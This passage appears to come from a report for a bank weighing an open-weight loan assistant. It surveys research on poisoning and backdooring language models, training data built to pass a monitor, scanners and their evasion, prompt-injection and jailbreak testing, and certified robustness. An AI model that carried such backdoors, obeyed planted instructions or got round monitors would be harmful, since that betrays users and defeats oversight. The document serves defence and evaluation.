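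Fine-tuning is an easier target because its datasets are smaller and often come from third parties. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern there. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports it too, for the filters that developers place around a model to block dangerous requests. A small, constant number of poisoned examples was enough to give such a filter a backdoor, whatever the size of the training set. The backdoor tended to weaken the filter overall, which might alert a careful tester.

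#### Data that passes screening

A supplier may cite the screening of training data as a reason for confidence, but screening each dataset separately can miss a backdoor that appears only when datasets are combined. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned small models on data that had little or no effect by itself, but created a backdoor when they repeated the training with similar clean data added. In a harmless version of the experiment, the hidden behaviour was answering in German. The rate of German answers rose from 0% to 72% for prompts with the trigger and stayed at 0% for prompts without it. In another version, the rate of harmful or hostile answers to prompts with the trigger rose from about 7% to 16%.

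Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast with clean examples teaches the model to connect the behaviour with the trigger. A bank that buys a fine-tuning dataset, tests it alone and finds no effect therefore still doesn't know what will happen when it mixes the dataset with its own letters. The experiments used models of up to eight billion weights and data that the researchers had constructed, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

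A determined attacker can also design training data to get past screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data for a small research model and practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. After enough attempts, the data passed the monitor and still made the model misaligned. However, developers have several other defences, and real attackers rarely get to practise against the monitor itself.

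Screening training data can fail even without an attacker. Engels and Nanda (2026), of Google DeepMind, report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. They studied training in which one model learns from answers written by another, the teacher. For some sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with a different model's removed a bad behaviour, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. They still don't know which features of the remaining data carried the behaviour. If a developer says it filtered its data, the bank therefore still has to test the trained model to find out whether the filtering worked.

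### What backdoor scanners can find

Because the bank has the weights, it can scan the model for backdoors as well as test it with prompts. Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, uses three patterns found in backdoored language models. First, these models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so certain prompts can make them repeat fragments, sometimes including the trigger. Second, when a trigger is present, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answers become unusually predictable. Third, part of a trigger or a garbled version often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording. The scanner extracts memorised text, tests suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

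*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces one fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which can take many forms. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

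These are good results for a hard problem. If the bank put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 100 before the scan, a clean result from a scanner that misses 5 in 41 and raises no false alarms would lower it to about 1 in 800. But this assumes that any backdoor in Granite would resemble those in the test, and an attacker who had read about the scanner would choose a different kind. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish the rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about once in 18 tries.

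Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, may miss other types, and should be one defence among several. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of one of the scanner's premises, that a backdoored model will reveal its poisoned data when sampled. The trigger in the test was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. For the bank, such a trigger might be a type of customer or a style of letter.

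#### Reading the weights directly

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the original, measures how strongly the changes act on each token in the vocabulary, and checks which token stands out against a handful of clean fine-tunes. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two models with fewer than half a billion weights each. But Khilar also found two ways to train a backdoored model so that the method never identified the trigger, often without weakening the backdoor. Resetting all the weights that the method reads to their original values did not remove the backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time.

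The method needs a trusted original. A bank that trusts IBM's Granite could use it to check a fine-tuned version downloaded from someone else. The bank couldn't use the method to clear Granite itself, because there is no earlier version known to be clean. Larger models are also harder to check. Khilar cites a study in which a weight-based detector separated clean from poisoned add-ons perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but at seven billion did little better than guessing.

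#### Hosted models and monitoring in use

Customers of hosted models can examine only the models' replies. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes an attempt to find backdoor triggers from replies alone, by feeding each model's output back to it as the next input. Across six backdoored models, this method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. For one of the six models, neither method found a trigger.

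A backdoor may be easier to detect when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes linear probes, which are simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to identify when it is about to misbehave. On models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors, the probes distinguished these moments from normal operation almost perfectly, without being given the trigger. A bank with its own copy of the weights could run such a probe alongside the loan assistant. Nobody has shown that it would work as well on a backdoor planted by an attacker who expected it.

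### What no scanner could find

Scanners will improve, but there are mathematical limits on what they can achieve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm plants a backdoor, then sells loan applicants a service that tells them which tiny changes to their application, such as to the last digits of the amount, guarantee approval.

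Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from one that an honest firm would have delivered. An algorithm is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove two main results.

- If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier such that a tester who can only submit inputs will never, in any feasible time, find even one input on which it differs from the original.
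- For two simple kinds of classifier, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that two well-studied mathematical problems are hard, one for each kind.

In the paper's second result, the attacker uses the client's own data and the agreed training method, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so screening the data would find nothing wrong. The paper concludes that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

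The theorem for full access to the weights covers simple classifiers, which are much less complicated than large language models. It also assumes that the attacker controls the training process, as a dishonest developer would. An attacker who can only slip documents into a dataset is in a weaker position, which *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves for a broad class of cases.

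Kaneko's argument is short. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if the text *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker has a sample *S* of texts labelled by *V*, and training on *S* produces a model whose backdoor fires on the right texts. Write *B*(Train(*S*), *x*) for whether it fires on *x*. The rule

*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

is then itself a way of recognising the trigger. If the backdoor misfires on at most 5% of texts with the trigger and at most 5% of those without it, *h* disagrees with *V* on at most 5% of all texts. So a training process that plants a backdoor has in effect learned what the trigger is, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same process and learn it too. A trigger rule too complicated for the defender to learn is also too complicated for the attacker to plant. In tests on four language models with seven to nine billion weights,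 Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

For the labelled examples, the defender needs texts known to set off the backdoor, and having the weights doesn't provide them. The bank might work out the rule after a fraud by collecting the applications that the assistant wrongly approved, but it has no such examples beforehand. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or tamper with the randomness, which are the cases where Goldwasser and colleagues' results apply.

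Dahlem and Vieira instead design adapters, small sets of extra weights used to fine-tune a model, so that the adapters cannot contain one kind of backdoor. Safety monitors that read a model's internal activity miss some of it, and an adapter could carry a hidden behaviour that operates entirely within the part they miss. In ServeGuard, the publisher builds the adapter so that it can read only what the monitor reads. The publisher then proves this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal the underlying data. In the paper's tests, making the proof took up to 48 seconds and checking it took well under one.

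This is about as strong as a certificate for a model file currently gets, but its scope is narrow. The proof covers the adapter, not the underlying model. It rules out only behaviour that the named monitor could not see, so a backdoor that the monitor could see but failed to recognise would still pass. It also applies only to the files the publisher committed to, which may not be the files a host is running.

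### Whether the running model is the one that was checked

The bank can verify the hashes each time it starts the model on its own servers, but a customer of a hosted service has no files to hash. Soule and Bergmann list more than ten platforms that offer Granite. Where the platform runs the model for its users, a customer sees only the model's name and its output. The host could save money by running a more heavily quantised version or passing some requests to a smaller model, and it could install an update without telling anyone. Sharif points out that someone can tamper with or substitute a model at every stage from training to use. Sharif adds that Sigstore's signatures cover stored files and not a model's outputs, and that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version.

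The bank could send the same prompts to the host and to its own verified copy and compare the answers. Because language models choose their words partly at random, this takes many prompts and some statistics. The test would probably detect that the host had substituted a much smaller model, but it might miss a slightly altered one. The host could also change the model after the test.

Runtime attestation gives more direct evidence. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can keep a program and its data in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't normally read. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of what it has loaded, called a measurement, and signs it. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the expected value. This means relying on the chip's maker instead of the host.

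The Weight Custody Manifest keeps a model's weights encrypted until the computer has proved what it is running (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The standard comes from OPAQUE, one of the companies that offer Granite.

1. The program asks a separate service, the key broker, for a random challenge that is valid only once. This prevents anyone from replaying an old proof.
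2. The processor signs a statement that combines the challenge, the measurement of the program, and a key for sending secrets to it. If required, the graphics processor provides evidence too.
3. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the challenge is fresh.
4. If everything matches, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only this program can open. If anything differs, it sends no key.

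OPAQUE designed the standard mainly to protect developers whose customers want to run a secret model on their own machines. Anyone can download Granite, so its weights don't need this protection. But the bank's fine-tuned version may have memorised parts of customers' letters, so the bank could use the manifest to make sure that a cloud provider runs it only on approved hardware.

The standard is at an early stage. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses invented evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests check the protocol's logic, not any hardware. Pogorelec also notes a limit of attestation in general. If an attacker physically extracts a key from a chip, signatures made with that key still look valid. Researchers have carried out such attacks on this type of hardware.

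A second project, TRACE, is meant to record what happened while the system ran. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. The Linux Foundation (2026) took over its governance in August. A TRACE record covers the computing environment, the software, the policies in force, the classification of the data and the tools that an AI agent used, and it carries a signature based on the hardware. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which shows interest but not how many organisations rely on TRACE. AMD and Intel sell the processors needed to produce these records, so they gain if customers start to demand such records.

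For the loan assistant, a record like this could show an auditor which software handled a given file and whether the rule against sending letters without approval was switched on. To show that the assistant ran the right model, the record would also have to include a hash of the weights, and the bank would have to compare that hash with the one from the version it tested. The attestation would still be valid if the tested version had a backdoor.

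## How resistance to attack is measured and what can be guaranteed

Even with an authentic copy of Granite and no sign of a backdoor, the bank doesn't know how its assistant will behave under attack. A loan applicant could hide an instruction to approve the loan in a file, and the assistant might follow it. Researchers estimate how often such attacks succeed by trying them on models in simulated workplaces and counting the successes. The results depend on both the model and how hard the testers tried.

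### Three properties called security

A report on a model's security can be about any of three properties:

- Resistance to agent hijacking. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent acts against its user. A hijacked loan assistant might send customers' records to a stranger.
- Resistance to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The user is the attacker, and the victims are usually other people.
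- Hacking ability, which is how well the model can break into computer systems when someone asks it to. Security teams want this skill as well as criminals.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), no publicly known hijacking attack worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did. A bank might reasonably choose GLM-5.2 to read loan files because it resists hijacking, while a government worried about criminals would pay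 more attention to the attacks it will build for users.

Refusal scores also depend on whether testers tried to get around the refusals. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, blocked every harmful request they made directly, but that jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One of these, a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, still worked unchanged. People can also remove the refusals from their own copy of an open-weight model.

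IBM's release threshold for Granite is based on AttaQ, which tests whether a model gives harmful answers. A good score therefore doesn't show that Granite will ignore an instruction written in a loan file.

### How a hijacking test works

Hijacking is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single input, with no reliable boundary between them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a series of tests with AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings, including a bank. A similar test of the loan assistant would go as follows.

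1. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising an applicant's file and drafting a reply.
2. The tester plants an instruction in the file, such as an order to email it to an outside address.
3. The agent works on the task with simulated tools, so no real email goes out.
4. A program checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. If it did, the attack succeeded.
5. The tester repeats this with other tasks, planted instructions and wordings, and some testers also repeat each attack several times. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

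The measured success rate of an attack can depend considerably on how success is judged. *INFUSE* (2026), a comparison of many models, judged the same runs in two ways. An AI judge counted 19.6% of the attacked runs as hijacked, while fixed checks counted 15.4%. For one small Llama model, the figures were 29.9% and 16.2%.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is not very capable. In tests on legal work, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that attackers hijacked an open model with 120 billion weights 31% of the time. They succeeded less often than against some stronger models because this model could not take in enough text and missed some of the planted instructions. Testers should therefore also report how often the agent completes its ordinary tasks.

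The quality of the attacks matters even more. CAISI ran its AgentDojo tests on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was then among the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tested them on the others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the three settings that the team had not used to develop them. The model is long out of date, but the experiment shows that testing only with old attacks can make a model look much more resistant than it is.

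An average can also hide the results that matter most. CAISI measured the success rate separately for five planted tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average was 57%, but the rates differed widely. For the bank, a 5% rate for leaking a customer's records would be worse than a 50% rate for sending a harmless email.

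### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

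The factor of 12 would be the same whether the rates were 1% and 12% or 5% and 60%, so a bank needs the actual rates for the kinds of harm it is worried about. The comparison also concerns particular developers' models, so it doesn't show that publishing a model's weights makes the model easier to hijack.

For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested hijacking by putting agents in a simulated office and planting attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents. It used 31 public attacks and four malicious tasks. For each model, task and route, CAISI found the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and then measured its success on another. This imitates an attacker who tries everything available online and uses whatever works best. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

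CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of attack than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered only one malicious task and one attack route, with five runs per model. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. Z.ai published no hijacking results of its own.

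CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did not test the version that Z.ai hosts, which might behave differently. It added no filters to the open-weight models, although a bank could add some. The tests also do not cover the risk that an assistant mixes up two customers' details when nobody is attacking it.

CAISI and the UK institute jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only on hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports overall benchmark scores, which include credit for partial progress, of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the leading American models.

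The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A bank can learn something from these results about the attackers it may face, but not whether an attacker could hijack an assistant built on Kimi K3.

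Much of the published testing of GLM-5.3, the model that Revolut serves to its engineers, also examines whether the model can help attackers. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, a record for an openly available model, without refusing any of the tasks. NIST estimated that its hacking ability was about four months behind the leading American systems, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Revolut would need a different kind of test to find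 out whether a comment planted in a code library could hijack its coding agents.

### A competition to hijack 13 models

Human attackers can find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks misses. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios with agents that used online tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. This requirement is realistic because few users read the full record of an agent's actions.

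The participants made 271,588 different attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants hijacked every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario those models faced.

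More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

After the competition, the organisers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker can develop an attack against a strong model and use it on weaker ones, so the bank can't assume it is safe just because nobody has yet developed attacks against Granite.

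Several features of the competition made attacks easier than usual. Attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked providers to switch off extra filters, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning, although such reasoning seemed to make Kimi K2 harder to hijack. However, attackers could plant only one piece of text and could not follow it up. The rates also include exploratory attempts that participants never submitted for judging, so they partly reflect the participants' skill and persistence.

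The models in the competition are now about a year old or older. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. A supplier that cites a result should say which round it came from.

### How open-weight models compare

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested three Chinese open-weight models with attacks that tamper with the user's task. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 23.2% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1, 17.4% against Kimi K2.5 and 12.9% against GLM-5. The study also tested four defences that change only the prompt. The most effective one for each model lowered the rates to 16.6%, 7.8% and 7.5% respectively, and the models still completed at least 96% of their ordinary tasks when not under attack. Such defences cost a bank almost nothing, but much of the risk remains. *Analysis of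 LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that filters outside the model helped against simple attacks but less against long and complex ones.

DeepSeek was also easier to hijack than GLM in *IterInject* (2026), which used an automated attacker that improves its text after each failure. Standard attacks rarely worked on the four models tested. The automated attacker succeeded 33% of the time against a GLM model and 90% against a DeepSeek model, with MiniMax and Qwen in between. Together with CAISI's results, this is reasonable evidence that GLM models resist hijacking better than DeepSeek's, although the studies used different versions of the models.

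*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that had to produce compliance records from documents in which attackers had planted instructions. The attacks succeeded between 84% and 90% of the time against three open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights, small models of the kind a bank can run most cheaply, and 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. But the open-weight models were older as well as much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show that openness made them vulnerable. The attacks succeeded 56% of the time against GPT-4o, an older closed model.

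Closed models also differ greatly in how often attackers can hijack them. On the legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attackers hijacked GPT-5.2 about 66% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 about 10% of the time. A bank that buys a hosted model because it expects closed models to be safer might still get one that attackers can often hijack.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them, because the tests measured different things. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition and about 10% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 in the legal tasks. The bank can't conclude from this that Opus 4.5 was twenty times as secure, because the attacks, tasks and success criteria all differed, and the competition's rate included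 thousands of failed experiments. Comparisons make sense only within one test that treats the models alike. Neither the competition nor CAISI's three assessments included Granite, so the bank will have to test it alongside the alternatives.

### Whether the government comparisons are neutral

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and assess "adversary AI systems". When CAISI released its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Because the head of its department wants to promote American products, CAISI has a reason to choose tests on which those products do well.

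The conditions of the GLM-5.2 assessment also favoured the American models. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for the capability tests, so that refusals would not lower their scores, but left them on for the security tests. The open-weight models had no such safeguards. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but the results show the American models at their most capable and their most secure, a combination the public can't get. Outsiders also can't fully check the hijacking results because CAISI keeps that test private.

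CAISI can reply that keeping a test private prevents developers from training their models to pass it, and that companies running an open-weight model do get it without safeguards. It has also published results that favour Chinese developers. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. In its hijacking tests, GLM-5.2 did better than any other open-weight model.

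Other groups have reached some similar conclusions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, like CAISI, puts GLM-5.2's performance on narrow hacking tasks at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6. Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI also found that jailbreaks work on DeepSeek's models. Participants in the Gray Swan competition did not know which model they were attacking. However, several of the developers being tested sponsored the event, and Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed it.

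The individual measurements therefore seem credible, but Lutnick's general conclusion doesn't follow from them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that attackers hijacked most often in the competition, is American. A bank should compare particular models under the conditions in which it would run them, rather than judge them by the developer's nationality.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose the bank tests its assistant with 300 hidden instructions and none of them works. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is

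0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049.

If the true rate were 1% or more, the bank would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean result. It can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

That may sound safe, but the bank will receive many files. If the rate is 1% and attackers send 100 files with hidden instructions, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63,

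or 63%. To keep this chance below 5%, the bank would need a rate of about 0.05% per attempt. Showing that by testing would take about 5,800 attempts without a single success.

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is often false. Suppose the bank's 300 attempts were 30 wordings, each tried on ten files. If each wording works on either every file or none, the bank has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit on the rate rises from 1% to about 9.5%. A supplier that reports the number of attempts should therefore also report the number of different attacks.

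The second calculation can also overestimate the risk. When CAISI repeated its five planted tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 attempts at each task would almost certainly have succeeded. The rise was smaller because some tasks rarely succeeded however often the attacker tried.

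#### An attacker who learns

The bank's test estimates the average chance of success across the attacks the bank tried. A determined attacker looks for the attack most likely to succeed and then keeps using it. The average can be below 1% even if one attack works every time, as long as that attack was missing from the test or made up a tiny part of it.

In the competition, between 0.5% and 1.3% of all attempts succeeded against the three Claude models. But when Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already worked on one of these models, at least half worked again. If an attacker has found a text that succeeds half the time, sending it in five files gives about a 97% chance of at least one success. An attacker who expects the bank to use Granite can search for such a text on a private copy, and the bank will see only the finished attack.

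A clean result in 300 attempts still shows that careless attackers using similar texts will rarely succeed, and rerunning the test can reveal that a new version of the model is worse than the last one. But a clean result sets no limit on what a skilled attacker can achieve. CAISI's automated test of GLM-5.2 is more informative about this because it shows how the success rate of the best attack found so far rises with the number of attacks tried. A bank could use such a curve to judge how much work an attacker would need, although a better search method might find a strong attack sooner.

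### What certified robustness guarantees

Some researchers try to prove that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. They call this certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that a model's output stays the same under a defined set of input changes. "Certified" here means that somebody has calculated the guarantee, not that an outside body has assessed the model.

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Suppose the bank uses a classifier to label scanned identity documents as genuine or forged. The classifier receives each scan as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for the brightness of each pixel. A forger might change many of these numbers slightly, so that a person sees no difference but the label changes from "forged" to "genuine".

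Randomised smoothing, one of the main methods, makes a new classifier out of the original one.

1. The program makes many copies of the scan and adds random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve whose width is *σ*.
2. The original classifier labels every noisy copy.
3. The new classifier's answer is the label that gets the most votes.
4. From the votes, the program calculates a cautious lower estimate *p*<sub>1</sub> of the winning label's share and a cautious upper estimate *p*<sub>2</sub> of the runner-up's.

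The answer is then certain to stay the same, apart from a small chance that the estimates are wrong, for every change to the scan smaller than the radius

*r* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>1</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>2</sub>)].

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point below which a share *p* of the area under a standard bell curve lies. The proof works because a small change to the scan moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. This limits how far the votes can shift, so a winning label with a big enough lead still wins.

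With *σ* = 0.5, *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, so the guarantee covers changing a single pixel by up to 0.64. If the scan has 10,000 pixels and the forger changes them all equally, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.0064 each, less than 1% of the brightness range.

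The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, including methods not yet invented. Passing tests, however many, cannot provide this assurance. However, the classifier has to run many times for every scan. Other methods avoid the statistical uncertainty by tracing the whole range of possible inputs through the model's layers, but they restrict the model's design and need too much computing power for large models.

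#### Why a guarantee may not bring security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that people expect more from these guarantees than they provide. Their main point is that a guarantee gives a distance within which the answer won't change, but doesn't show that the answer is right. If a forger has already altered the scan enough to get the label "genuine", that wrong label can also be guaranteed. Even a useless classifier that calls every document genuine would have a perfect guarantee for every scan.

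The guarantee also covers only changes that are small by the chosen measure. Rotating or shifting a scan slightly can change thousands of pixel values a lot while barely changing how it looks. Even by that measure, the radius is often too small to cover all the changes that people can't see, as in the example with 10,000 pixels. Most of these guarantees also don't cover backdoors or theft of the model. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the guaranteed radius knows not to search within it for successful attacks, so the bank should keep the radius secret.

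Cullen and colleagues worry that a word like "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other protections, and they warn of "security theater". The best reply, which they discuss, is that a partial improvement is still an improvement. They accept this but think the way people present the guarantees makes false confidence likely.

The reply seems right that a guaranteed radius is worth having, and is stronger than any test result, if the bank knows that its scans start out genuine and that an attacker can only make small changes to the pixels. But the objection is right that "certified robust" means little to a buyer unless the supplier states the radius, how it measures changes, what share of inputs get a guarantee, and how often the guaranteed answers are correct.

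The method is currently of little use for the loan assistant. The assistant writes letters and uses tools, so there is no short list of classes to vote on. Hiding a paragraph in a loan file is also a large change by most measures. Researchers have begun to prove that text classifiers can withstand a limited number of edits, but a guarantee against a few changed characters would not cover whole added sentences.

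The bank can get firmer guarantees from the software around the model. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text from controlling their actions. If the loan assistant has no tool for approving loans, and no other program acts on what it writes, a hidden instruction can't make it approve one, however it is worded. If the assistant can read only one applicant's file at a time and keeps nothing from earlier cases, it can't leak other customers' details from the bank's files. These limits depend on ordinary code and access rules, which the bank's programmers can read and check. They don't ensure the letter is accurate, so somebody still has to compare it with the file before sending it.

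## Certificates about the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind IBM's Granite certificate, sets requirements for the organisation, covering who makes decisions about AI, how they assess risks, what records they keep and what they do when something goes wrong. It does not set a maximum attack success rate for models or prescribe a hijacking test. Suppliers also offer buyers ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, which cover how an organisation protects information.

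### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) has identical text. Any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them can apply the standard, so IBM could seek a certificate for developing Granite and the bank could seek one for using it.

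In March 2026 the European standards bodies adopted ISO's *Information technology* (2023) as a European standard without changes. A certificate still doesn't prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard is mainly about an organisation's practices, while the Act targets particular AI systems.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same headings as the corresponding clauses of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001.

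| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role, whose requirements matter, and what the management system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, plan impact assessments, set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents |
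| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments at intervals or after significant changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits, and have top management review the system |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures, look for their causes and keep them from recurring |

The most important decisions fall under clause 6. If IBM were worried that Granite might reveal personal details from its training data, it would take these steps:

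1. It sets criteria for which risks it will accept.
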